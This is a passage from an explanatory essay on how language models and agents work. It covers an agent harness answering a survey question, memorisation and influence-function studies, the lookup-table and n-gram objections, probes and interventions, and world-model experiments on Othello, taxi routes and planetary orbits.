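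Brains and chips also differ in other ways. The timing of a neuron's signals varies continuously, its connections change as it works, and it belongs to a living body. One of these differences may turn out to matter, but an objection based on it would no longer be about binary. If thinking requires connections that change with use, a model with fixed weights fails the test even on an analog chip, while a digital system that kept learning might pass. John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by rules never amounts to understanding, which a later section discusses, also applies to programs in general, no matter how many different symbols they use. Integrated information theory does make the physical structure of the hardware decisive, but it is a theory of consciousness rather than of thinking.

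The comparison with neurons refutes one argument against thinking machines, but it gives no evidence that machines think. A spreadsheet also consists of simple parts, and hardly anyone concludes that it thinks. Keller and Eisenmann similarly decline to rule out cognition in language models on the basis of what they call overly simplistic reductionist arguments.

### An agent at work on one question

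The second half of the phrase, "runs research tasks", describes something that many people now use. In a poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51% of Americans said that they use AI for research. A language model on its own can only output probabilities for tokens, so it can't open a web page or run a program. An agent can, because it has a second component. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, define it with a formula:

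Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness

The harness is ordinary code that builds the prompts, processes the model's answers, calls outside tools and tracks the task's state. It repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete, without a person guiding each step.

Suppose someone asks an agent how much the use of ChatGPT grew among US adults between 2025 and 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report, give the figures: 44% of adults now use it, up from 34% a year earlier. An agent could get to the answer like this:

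1. **The harness builds a prompt.** It combines the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's question.
2. **The model writes a search request.** Token by token, it produces the name of the search tool and a query such as "share of US adults who use ChatGPT 2026". At this point the request is only text.
3. **The harness carries out the search.** It recognises the request by its format, pauses the model and sends the query to a search engine. This is a real look-up in an index of web pages.
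4. **The results enter the prompt.** The harness adds titles and short excerpts to the text and runs the model again. The model writes a request to open Pew's report, and the harness downloads it and adds its text as well.
5. **The model selects the figures.** The report contains other percentages that could be mistaken for the right ones. For example, 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, and about half of all adults use some chatbot.
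6. **The model writes a line of code, and a separate program runs it.** The line might be (44 − 34) / 34 × 100, and the result is 29.4. This is real program execution.
7. **The model writes the answer.** It might report a rise of 10 percentage points, or about 29%. The reply contains no further request, so the harness ends the cycle and shows the text to the user.

In this example, the harness did the look-up by searching and downloading, and a conventional program did the division. The model chose the query, the report, the two figures and the formula. Everything it "learned" about Pew's survey came from text in the prompt.

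The tools are reliable only within their own steps. If the model had told the program to divide by 44 instead of 34, the program would have returned 22.7 just as reliably. The model also generates the text of the final answer, and could in principle write a number that differs from the program's result. If the harness did not pause the model after step 2, the model might even make up plausible search results. A user who wants to know whether a search took place should check the harness's log, because the model's statement that it searched is also generated text.

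According to a footnote in Pew's report, in earlier years Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about ChatGPT whether they had ever used it. In 2026 the question also covered other chatbots. Part of the rise from 34% to 44% could therefore come from the new wording, and a careful researcher would say so. The search engine and the calculator won't add that warning, so if it appears in the agent's answer, the model supplied it. The model may have worked out how the change could affect the result, or it may have added the warning because reports on surveys often contain one. The log of the agent's actions would look the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which happened.

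### How much the tools contribute

The same model can perform very differently with and without tools. Lin cites figures showing that retrieving web pages raised GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0% on FreshQA, a test with questions about current facts. The model was the same in both conditions, so the gain came from what the surrounding software put into the prompt. GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test, against 0.00 to 0.44 for models without such tools. This result is harder to interpret because the models differed as well as the tools.

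Lin also reports that PaperQA2, an agent that retrieves and summarises scientific papers, reached a precision of 85.2% on questions about the literature. Experts with doctorate-level training, internet access and up to a week per set of questions reached 73.8%. Precision counts only attempted questions, so declining to answer when unsure can raise it. The result shows that a system that includes a model can find facts in papers very well, but not how much of that success comes from the search.

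This raises the question of whether to look for thinking in the model or in the whole system. A historian who asks an archivist to fetch a letter may have thought hard about which letter to request. If only such choices count, one should look for thinking in the model. If reliable results count, one could credit the whole system, including its search engine and calculator. Lin says the cycle can work as a decision-making controller, even though each call to the model is still next-token prediction. For tests of ability, Lin recommends judging the complete system, with its tools and settings specified. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to rely on an agent, but understanding how the model makes its choices requires studying the model separately.

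### The practical cost of a wrong picture

A language model without search tools can generate a reference the same way it generates any other text, rather than looking it up in a database, so the work it names may not exist. In the US court case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers relied on precedents that a chatbot had invented. Courts responded with orders on disclosing and certifying the use of AI, but Lin points out that some of these orders regulate "AI use" in general rather than the specific danger of invented sources. Checking that each cited case exists would address that danger directly.

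Mishra suspects that the database picture makes people trust chatbots too much. The survey did not test this, and the evidence on trust is mixed. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), a survey of 2,002 adults, found that between 63% and 70% trusted such information at least somewhat on topics such as health and elections. Much of the gap may come from the wording, since another 49% of the Americans trusted AI some of the time, which brings the US total to 70%.

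The database picture also confuses people about privacy, because they may imagine that whatever they type goes straight into the model's knowledge. Conversations don't change the weights, but Lin points out that a product may store logs, user profiles and documents outside the model. The software can insert these into later prompts, and a company may use logs to train a future model. A user will therefore learn more by asking what the company stores, for how long, and whether it trains on it than by asking "Does it remember me?"

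People who think of an AI system as a script may wrongly expect the same question always to get the same answer, or expect developers to fix an error by rewriting one rule. Developers can change the instructions, add a filter or train the model further, but further training alters the same weights that the model uses for everything else, so other behaviour can change too.

An AI agent can only do what humans tell it to do in the sense that developers built it and a user sets its task, but neither specifies every step. The user in the example never mentioned Pew or gave a formula. But this freedom doesn't shift responsibility to the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

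People who know that a model predicts tokens can make the opposite mistake and underestimate the system around it. The publisher SAGE warns in its guidelines that a model trained on data up to a certain year may have incomplete knowledge. The weights do have this limit, but an agent can look up newer work, and then the reader needs to know whether it found good sources and reported them correctly. It is also a mistake to dismiss every output as copied text, although models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. The next section covers how often this happens.

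Treating a model as a human expert can also mislead, because a model that does well on a task may not help the people who use it. Lin describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial using the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then combined their assessments. Those doctors scored 82 to 85%, against 75% for doctors with conventional resources. How the doctors and the model worked together seems to explain much of the difference in results, although the trials were separate and other factors may have varied.

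The lay phrase is right that an AI system is a machine running software and that agents can carry out real searches and calculations. The model is also digital, as "binary" implies. It consists of stored numbers, so researchers who have the weights can copy it exactly, stop the calculation after any layer, change a single activation and run it again. This lets them test claims about how the model reaches its answers.

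## Does a model only recombine word statistics and memorised text?

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues make the best-known argument that language models merely rearrange human writing. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot repeats words without knowing what they mean. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how those forms combine, without reference to meaning.

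The argument makes one claim about meaning and another about mechanism. The first is that languages pair forms, such as written words, with meanings, but the training text contains only the forms. It also doesn't include the experience of sharing a thought with a listener. According to the argument, the output seems coherent because readers interpret any text by imagining who wrote it and why, even when nobody did. A later section discusses whether a system can learn meaning from text alone. Experiments can test the second claim, that the model stitches together pieces of text from its training data.

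Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, defend a similar view of newer models. They say a model answers "Neil Armstrong" when asked who first walked on the Moon because those words most often complete that sentence in its training text. On this account, models seem to reason because they can reproduce the form of the many explanations and arguments in human writing. Telling a model to think step by step improves its answers because written-out steps tend to go with right answers in the training text. The Armstrong example is convincing for a sentence that many people have written, but it doesn't explain what a model does with a prompt that nobody has written before, which is the case for most long prompts.

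### Counting word sequences

The simplest program that fits the parrot description is an n-gram model. It predicts the next word by counting which words followed the previous n − 1 words in its training text. For n = 2, it considers only the last word. Suppose that the training text consists of three sentences:

- the dog chased the cat
- the cat chased the mouse
- the cat slept

"The" occurs five times. "Cat" follows it three times, and "dog" and "mouse" follow it once each, so the model gives "cat" a probability of 3/5 and "dog" and "mouse" 1/5 each.

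This model can write a new sentence, such as "the dog chased the mouse". That sentence has a probability of 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25, because every other step in it is certain. Writing a new sentence therefore doesn't prove that a model does more than count. The model's mistakes are more informative. It gives "the dog slept" a probability of 0, because "slept" never follows "dog" in the text. It can also write "the cat chased the cat chased the cat", because it ignores everything before the last word.

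A longer context prevents such nonsense but leaves too few examples to count. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 10⁹⁴ (50,000²⁰) sequences of 20 tokens are possible. A training text of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion of them. Most of the 10⁹⁴ are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10²⁰ sensible sequences, over six million times as many as the training text could contain. Apart from quotations and stock phrases, almost every prompt of that length is new, so a program that counts what followed it in the training text has nothing to count. N-gram models therefore use shorter sequences. Bender and colleagues put the usual limit at five words and acknowledge that transformers can use much more of the text.

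The linguist Noam Chomsky raised a related objection to the statistical models of the 1950s. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, but only the first is grammatical. A model that relies on counts could rate them as equally remote from English, because neither had ever occurred.

LLMs do better at grammar than this objection suggests. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Millière and Buckner report an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text in which subjects and verbs stood next to each other. The models still chose the right verb form in new sentences with many words between the subject and the verb. Counts of whole sequences could not have produced this result, because the training text contained no such sentences.

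Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reject the view that LLMs are just n-gram models on an unprecedented scale. But they also cite several studies suggesting that LLMs learn n-gram statistics among other things. These statistics are enough to predict many tokens. After "the United States of", an LLM and a program that only counts word sequences will both rank "America" first, so their agreement on such tokens can't show how the LLM works elsewhere. The informative cases are those where the word that determines the prediction is too far back for the n-gram to include.

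### A table of every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation purely by look-up. It searches a giant database of all possible exchanges for what the user has typed and returns the matching reply. Block used it to object to the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. He argued that this machine could pass without being intelligent, so passing does not prove intelligence.

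An LLM does not work by looking up a stored reply to every possible prompt. A table with a reply to every 20-token prompt would need 10⁹⁴ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe or the 1.6 × 10¹² weights in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Millière and Buckner add that LLMs demonstrably produce text that is not in their training data.

Block's argument still matters. With unlimited storage, someone could run an LLM on every prompt up to some length, always taking the most probable token, and record the replies in a table. The table would give the same replies as the LLM to those prompts, so good conversation alone cannot show that a system thinks. The LLM and the table differ in how they produce their replies, as do the programs LOOK-UP and EQUATION in the first section.

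### How much text a model can store

A model too small for a complete table could still store a lot of text and reuse it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how often this happens. They chose three models whose complete training data is public, so they could search it for every stretch of text the models produced. In one condition, a model received the first 50 tokens of a training document, a standard way to provoke recitation. In another, it received sentences that did not occur in the training data.

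| Prompt | Average longest stretch shared with the training data | Outputs of 50 or more tokens that occur in full in a training document |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a training document | 25 to 32 tokens | 14 to 52 in 10,000 |
| Ordinary sentence | 13 to 18 tokens | at most 3 in 10,000 |

The researchers also ran the models with no prompt or with a single common word. In three of the four combinations of model and training dataset, the models reproduced about as much training text as they did when given the openings of documents, or more. Most of this text was software licences, code and templates, which occur many times in the data. All three models had only gone through pretraining, so finished chatbots may behave differently.

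A shared stretch of 13 to 18 tokens is also weaker evidence of copying than it seems. To make sure their prompts were new, Barmina and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers. They found 826 of the sentences word for word in the largest data set, which has about 6 trillion tokens. Some of these matches may have come from the volunteers' own website, but short, ordinary sentences often recur without anyone copying them.

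Even a long match does not prove that a model stored the text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model that can add may write an equation correctly without having encountered it. They therefore measure memorisation by compression. An ideal code needs −log₂(p) bits for a text to which a model gives the probability p. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to record. To separate memory of one text from general knowledge of the language, they compare the model with a reference model:

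memorised bits = log₂(p of the model) − log₂(p of the reference model)

If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰ and the model under study gives it 1 in 2²⁰, the second model has memorised 60 − 20 = 40 bits of the sentence. A negative difference counts as 0.

To measure how much a model can memorise, the researchers trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂(2,048) = 11 bits, so a string carries 704 bits. As the researchers added more strings, the amount that a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 strings. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the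 extra bits did not store more data.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights has a capacity of 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. At about four characters per token, that is around 60 terabytes of plain text, more than 16,000 times the model's capacity. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of the text is predictable and so compresses well. But Morris and colleagues give a size of 7 terabytes for the same 15 trillion tokens, which is still over 1,900 times the model's capacity.

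The estimate comes from models with at most 20 million weights, and it depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier figure of about 2 bits per weight, based on made-up facts instead of random strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-string experiment with its own transformers and got about 0.8. Lower figures make it even less plausible that a model stores its whole training text. Still, 3.6 gigabytes could hold about 7,000 novels of 500,000 characters each, so a model has plenty of room for famous passages and often-repeated text.

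Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a 64-token passage and checked whether it produced the rest. With a very small training set, the models completed every training passage correctly. With larger sets, the rate fell but stayed above zero, settling at almost exactly the rate for passages outside the training set. The remaining successes therefore seem to come from predicting well rather than from recall. The models also began to improve on unseen text only when the training set exceeded their capacity. This may be because a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common.

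### Tracing answers to training documents

Capacity limits how much a model can recite, but it doesn't show where a particular answer comes from. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its full training data within seconds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. One matching stretch is "Her career took off when she won the 1988", and the next begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". No single match covers both stretches, so presumably no training document contains the whole sentence in those words.

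This looks like the stitching that Bender and colleagues describe, but a person who wrote a biography of Dion from scratch would also produce many stretches of text that already exist somewhere. A match shows that the model could have learned the words from a document, but it doesn't show that the document affected the answer.

Influence functions try to estimate that difference. Removing a document and training the model again would measure it directly, but doing this for millions of documents would cost far too much. Researchers instead compare two lists of slopes, which indicate how the loss on the document and the loss on the answer change with each weight. If the slopes for two weights are (2, −1) for the document and (1, −1) for the answer, the dot product is 2×1 + (−1)×(−1) = 3. The result is positive, so a training step that lowers the loss on the document also lowers the loss on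 the answer. The full formula adds a correction:

influence = (slopes for the answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ (slopes for the document)

The matrix H describes how the slopes change as the weights change. It is far too large to compute for an LLM, so every practical method approximates it.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion. For each model, they used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

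The answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. It appeared there for only two mathematical questions with the smaller model and none with the larger one. The researchers found intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500, so the answers were not simply missing from the data.

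Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Many of these documents explained the procedure, and one was JavaScript code that computes (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1). Documents that showed how to compute a slope ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to these problems draws on procedures from many documents and is unlike retrieval.

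The researchers could only search a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside it. They consider this unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant. They also left out the effect of post-training, and their questions were easy compared with what current models can solve.

A newer study, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), casts some doubt on influence functions. The researchers trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical construction. They selected cases that a model got right only if it had trained on those sentences, and checked whether influence functions could find the sentences. For one construction, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. Many of the other sentences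 were only loosely related. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, they might mention Paris but not France.

Influential documents often don't contain the answer even when the model has learned a plain fact, so if they don't contain the answer to a mathematical question, that doesn't prove the model worked it out. But Ruis and colleagues found a clear difference between factual and mathematical questions using the same method and documents for both. The models that Sindlinger and colleagues trained were also much smaller, and influence functions may work differently on larger ones.

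Their retraining also shows how much a model depends on particular sentences. In one test, models had to prefer "I'm not playing anymore" to "I'm playing anymore". The largest model was right 86% of the time, but only 54% when the relevant sentences were left out of its training data, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It had apparently learned from direct examples and could not work out the rule from the rest of the text. With facts, removing the relevant sentences lowered the accuracy of a model trained on Wikipedia only from 20.5% to 17.3%. However, the search may have missed some statements of the facts, and on a multiple-choice test a model can get some answers right because a tempting wrong one has disappeared.

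*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces individual components of a model to the training data that formed them, then changes that data to check the link.

### The argument from the training objective

Many people dismiss these experiments as irrelevant, arguing that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. This is the redescription fallacy from the first section. Millière and Buckner criticise it for confusing what a system is trained to do with how it works.

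Models trained for the same goal can work in different ways, so the goal can't show whether a model only recombines word statistics and memorised text. After "the", the n-gram model from the three sentences gives probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which lead to an average loss of 0.95 on the training text. Equal probabilities of 1/3 would lead to 1.10, and no other probabilities based only on the last word give a loss as low as 0.95. Counting is therefore a way of minimising the same loss that an LLM's pretraining minimises. But the transformers in the agreement experiment could match a verb to a subject several words away, which the n-gram model cannot do.

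The objection is right to draw attention to the training data, because an ability can seem to come from nowhere when the data was full of examples. Millière and Buckner note that nobody should be surprised if a model suggests plausible chess moves after training on thousands of games. But we cannot tell from the training data alone whether the model recalls sequences of moves or keeps track of the pieces.

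A single model may also combine memorisation with more general rules. Beckmann and Queloz argue that LLMs contain a range of mechanisms, from reciting stored text and matching short sequences to applying compact rules. They think it is a mistake to ask whether LLMs "really" memorise or understand, because the answer can differ from one task to the next.

### Between look-up and reasoning

The evidence refutes the claims that an LLM only counts word sequences and that it only looks up stored answers. It does not refute the more careful sceptic's view, described in the first section, that models are reliable only when they interpolate.

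Interpolation estimates a new value from the known values on either side of it, without looking up the answer or applying the underlying rule. Suppose a program stores the squares of 1, 2 and 3, which are 1, 4 and 9, and draws straight lines between these points. For 2.5, which is not in its table, it returns 6.5, close to the true value of 6.25. If it extends the last line to 10, it returns 44 instead of 100. Without ever squaring a number, the program handles new inputs well as long as they lie between familiar ones.

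The agreement experiment is evidence against a simple version of this view, because the models handled a kind of sentence that had been excluded from their training text. The results of Ruis and colleagues are compatible with both sides. A model that draws on many documents about slopes may have learned the formula, or it may blend many worked examples that resemble the question. Ruis and colleagues say that LLM reasoning may still be brittle and depend on the statistics of the training data. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's idea of "approximate retrieval", discussed again in connection with the chain of thought, is a similar view.

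It is obvious which numbers lie between familiar ones, but with language this depends on what counts as similar. Two slope problems with different numbers share few sequences of digits but require the same procedure. If sharing a procedure makes them similar, then interpolating between them is very close to applying a rule, and the sceptic has conceded most of the argument. If similarity means similar wording and numbers, the claim implies that models should fail when someone changes those features but keeps the procedure the same. Researchers have tested this with altered problems, which a later section covers. Such a test only counts if the sceptic specifies in advance which problems are similar, because otherwise they can explain any success as a familiar case and any failure as a new one.

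## Do language models form internal models of what the text describes?

If a model that suggests chess moves keeps track of the pieces, some of its internal numbers must correspond to the board, and it must use those numbers to choose its moves. Researchers call this kind of internal representation of a situation a world model. They have found a clear example in a small network trained on a board game, but there is much less evidence that chatbots have models of the real world.

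### Probes and interventions

A network that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" may represent the subject as plural. To test this, researchers first check whether its activations contain this information. They run the network on many sentences with known singular or plural subjects, record the activations at some layer, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart.

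A linear probe computes the dot product of the activation vector and a list of weights. Suppose that the vector at "cabinet" is (2, 1), the probe's weights are (0.6, −0.8), and a positive result means that the sentence's subject is plural. The result is 0.6×2 − 0.8×1 = 0.4, so the probe correctly classifies the subject as plural, even though "cabinet" is singular. If the probe is also right about new sentences, the vector contains information about the subject.

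The network might not use that information, so researchers also alter the vector to see whether the output changes. In the example, they could subtract 0.4 times the probe's weights from the vector, which gives (1.76, 1.32). The probe's result is now 0.6×1.76 − 0.8×1.32 = 0, so it can no longer distinguish singular from plural. If the network then mixes up "is" and "are", it was using the information they removed. Millière and Buckner report that in 2022 Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a language model and that its subject-verb agreement got worse.

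Many philosophers add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Suppose a certain signal in a frog's brain is usually set off by flies but sometimes by bees. If the signal stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "fly or bee" and is never wrong. A common solution is to define what the signal stands for by its function. Evolution preserved the signal because it helped frogs catch flies, so it stands for flies and is wrong when a bee sets it off. Training can play a similar role in a network, because it preserves activations that help predict the right verb.

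Researchers can test whether a network's mistake came from misrepresenting the text. Suppose a network writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe classifies the subject as plural, and shifting the activations towards "singular" corrects the verb, the network probably misrepresented the subject. If the probe classifies the subject as singular, the mistake probably arose in a later step.

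### A network trained on Othello moves

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. A move that flips nothing is illegal, so the legal moves depend on the colours of discs across the board.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Each token named the square where a player had put a disc. The data contained no boards, colours or rules, and nothing in the tokens indicated which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second version, trained on about 112,000 championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the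 time.

To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and retrained it. When the retrained network continued games with that opening, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They next trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares. A nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer. The probe itself might have been computing the board from traces of the moves, so the researchers also tried it on a network with random weights. It misclassified about 26% of squares there, so most of its success must come from what Othello-GPT had learned.

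The intervention changed one disc on this internal board:

1. The researchers ran the network on an unfinished game and recorded the board that the probe found, with a white disc on E6, for example.
2. They adjusted the activations at the last move, step by step, until the probe reported a black disc there.
3. They let the next layer run and made the change again, because later layers partly restored the original disc. They repeated this up to the last layer.
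4. They compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

In 1,000 such cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes about which moves were legal on the altered board, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones. Without the intervention, the average was 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could lead to the altered board, so recalled games can't explain the results. The predictions averaged only 0.06 mistakes in those cases, compared with 2.59 without the intervention.

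Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why linear probes had failed. The network labels each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A black disc's label therefore changes after every move, and a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its answer on every other turn, which a weighted sum can't do. Linear probes for black, white and empty classified about 75% of squares correctly, while probes for "mine", "yours" and empty reached 99.6%.

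This discovery also made the intervention much simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding one vector to the activations at each layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction for "mine"

The predictions then contained an average of 0.10 mistakes, compared with 2.72 when nothing was changed. Adding the direction for "empty" removed a disc, with 0.02 mistakes. A linear probe is too simple to compute the board by itself, so its success is better evidence that the network had already computed it.

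The result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

### One board or many local rules?

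Othello-GPT seems to work less systematically than software a programmer would write, which would probably update the board after each move and then apply the rules to it. Millière and Buckner describe a 2024 analysis by a researcher known as jylin04 and colleagues, which found that the network uses a "bag of heuristics". It combines many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. These rules sometimes conflict, but their sum is usually right.

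Nanda and colleagues found another sign of this. From about move 30 onwards, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the network does not always work out the whole board first. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so the network may use shortcuts, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded by certain discs. But changing a disc in late games changed the predictions, with an average of 0.11 mistakes, so the network was still using the board.

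A model that uses local rules may still have a world model, because enough of those rules together can represent the board correctly. But the rules might match the real board in familiar situations and contradict one another elsewhere. Checking whether each predicted move is legal isn't enough to test for this.

### Taxi routes with detours

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to show that checking whether a model's moves are legal can be a weak test of whether it has an internal model of the board. Players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in over 99% of positions.

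The researchers therefore designed two stricter tests. One checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation, and the other checks whether it allows different continuations after two sequences that lead to different situations. Both tests consider continuations of many steps, because the difference between two situations may not matter until much later.

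They applied the tests to networks trained on directions through Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as "east, north". The networks never received the real street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network trained on the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, one on shortest routes after random changes to the lengths of streets, and one on random walks. The researchers then forced random detours by replacing some of a network's turns with other legal ones. In the table, "same place" is a network's score for allowing the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, and the last three columns show how often a network completed a valid route.

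| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Same place | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% or more | 99% or more |

All three networks produced a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places in 97% of cases. But with detours at 1% of turns, about a third of its routes failed. Its training examples averaged about 40 tokens, and almost the same share of routes that long would contain at least one detour (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). This suggests that a single unexpected turn was usually enough to make a route fail.

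Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. For the network trained on random walks, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The probes found the right intersection over 90% of the time even in networks that failed the stricter tests, so good probe results don't guarantee that a network has a coherent map. But training on random walks, which cover many streets and turns that no efficient route would include, made a large difference. The network trained this way still completed 97% of its routes when half of all turns were forced.

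Othello-GPT showed the same pattern. The version trained on random games did well on both stricter tests and played nearly perfect games after forced moves, while the version trained on championship games failed both tests and broke down immediately when moves were forced. If the network trained on random games consists of many local rules, those rules track the board very consistently.

### Planetary orbits

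Consistency on one task still leaves open whether a network can apply what it has learned to another. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force, and the same law also applies to problems other than orbits:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

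In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of positions. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. The researchers then trained it further on a small sample of the forces acting on planets. They assumed that a network that had learned Newton's law should need few examples to predict the rest.

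Its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described them in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), doesn't include the distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, velocities and positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

The same study raises doubts about how much of the board Othello models learn. After further training to report the whole board, a model often got some discs wrong, but its incorrect board allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting legal moves doesn't require a model to distinguish such boards.

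The failure on orbits seems to come partly from how the researchers set up the training. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. It had learned this only roughly. They gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many earlier positions a network could use. Then they trained linear probes for the forces and for the shape of the ellipse:

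| Earlier positions available | R² for the forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The reason is easiest to see in one dimension. With short time steps, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

If a planet moves from position 10 to position 12 in one step, it would reach 14 in the next step without any force. If it reaches 13.5 instead, the force accounts for the missing 0.5. A network that sees only two positions therefore almost has to compute the force to predict the next one, while a network that sees 100 can fit a curve to them. Curve-fitting also gave more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy doesn't necessarily favour learning the law behind the force.

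Liu and colleagues used probes but no interventions, so it remains open whether the networks used the quantities the probes detected. Still, their results show that a transformer can encode Newtonian forces under the right conditions. The failure in the 2025 study therefore doesn't prove that transformers in general are limited to curve-fitting.

### Maps in models trained on ordinary text

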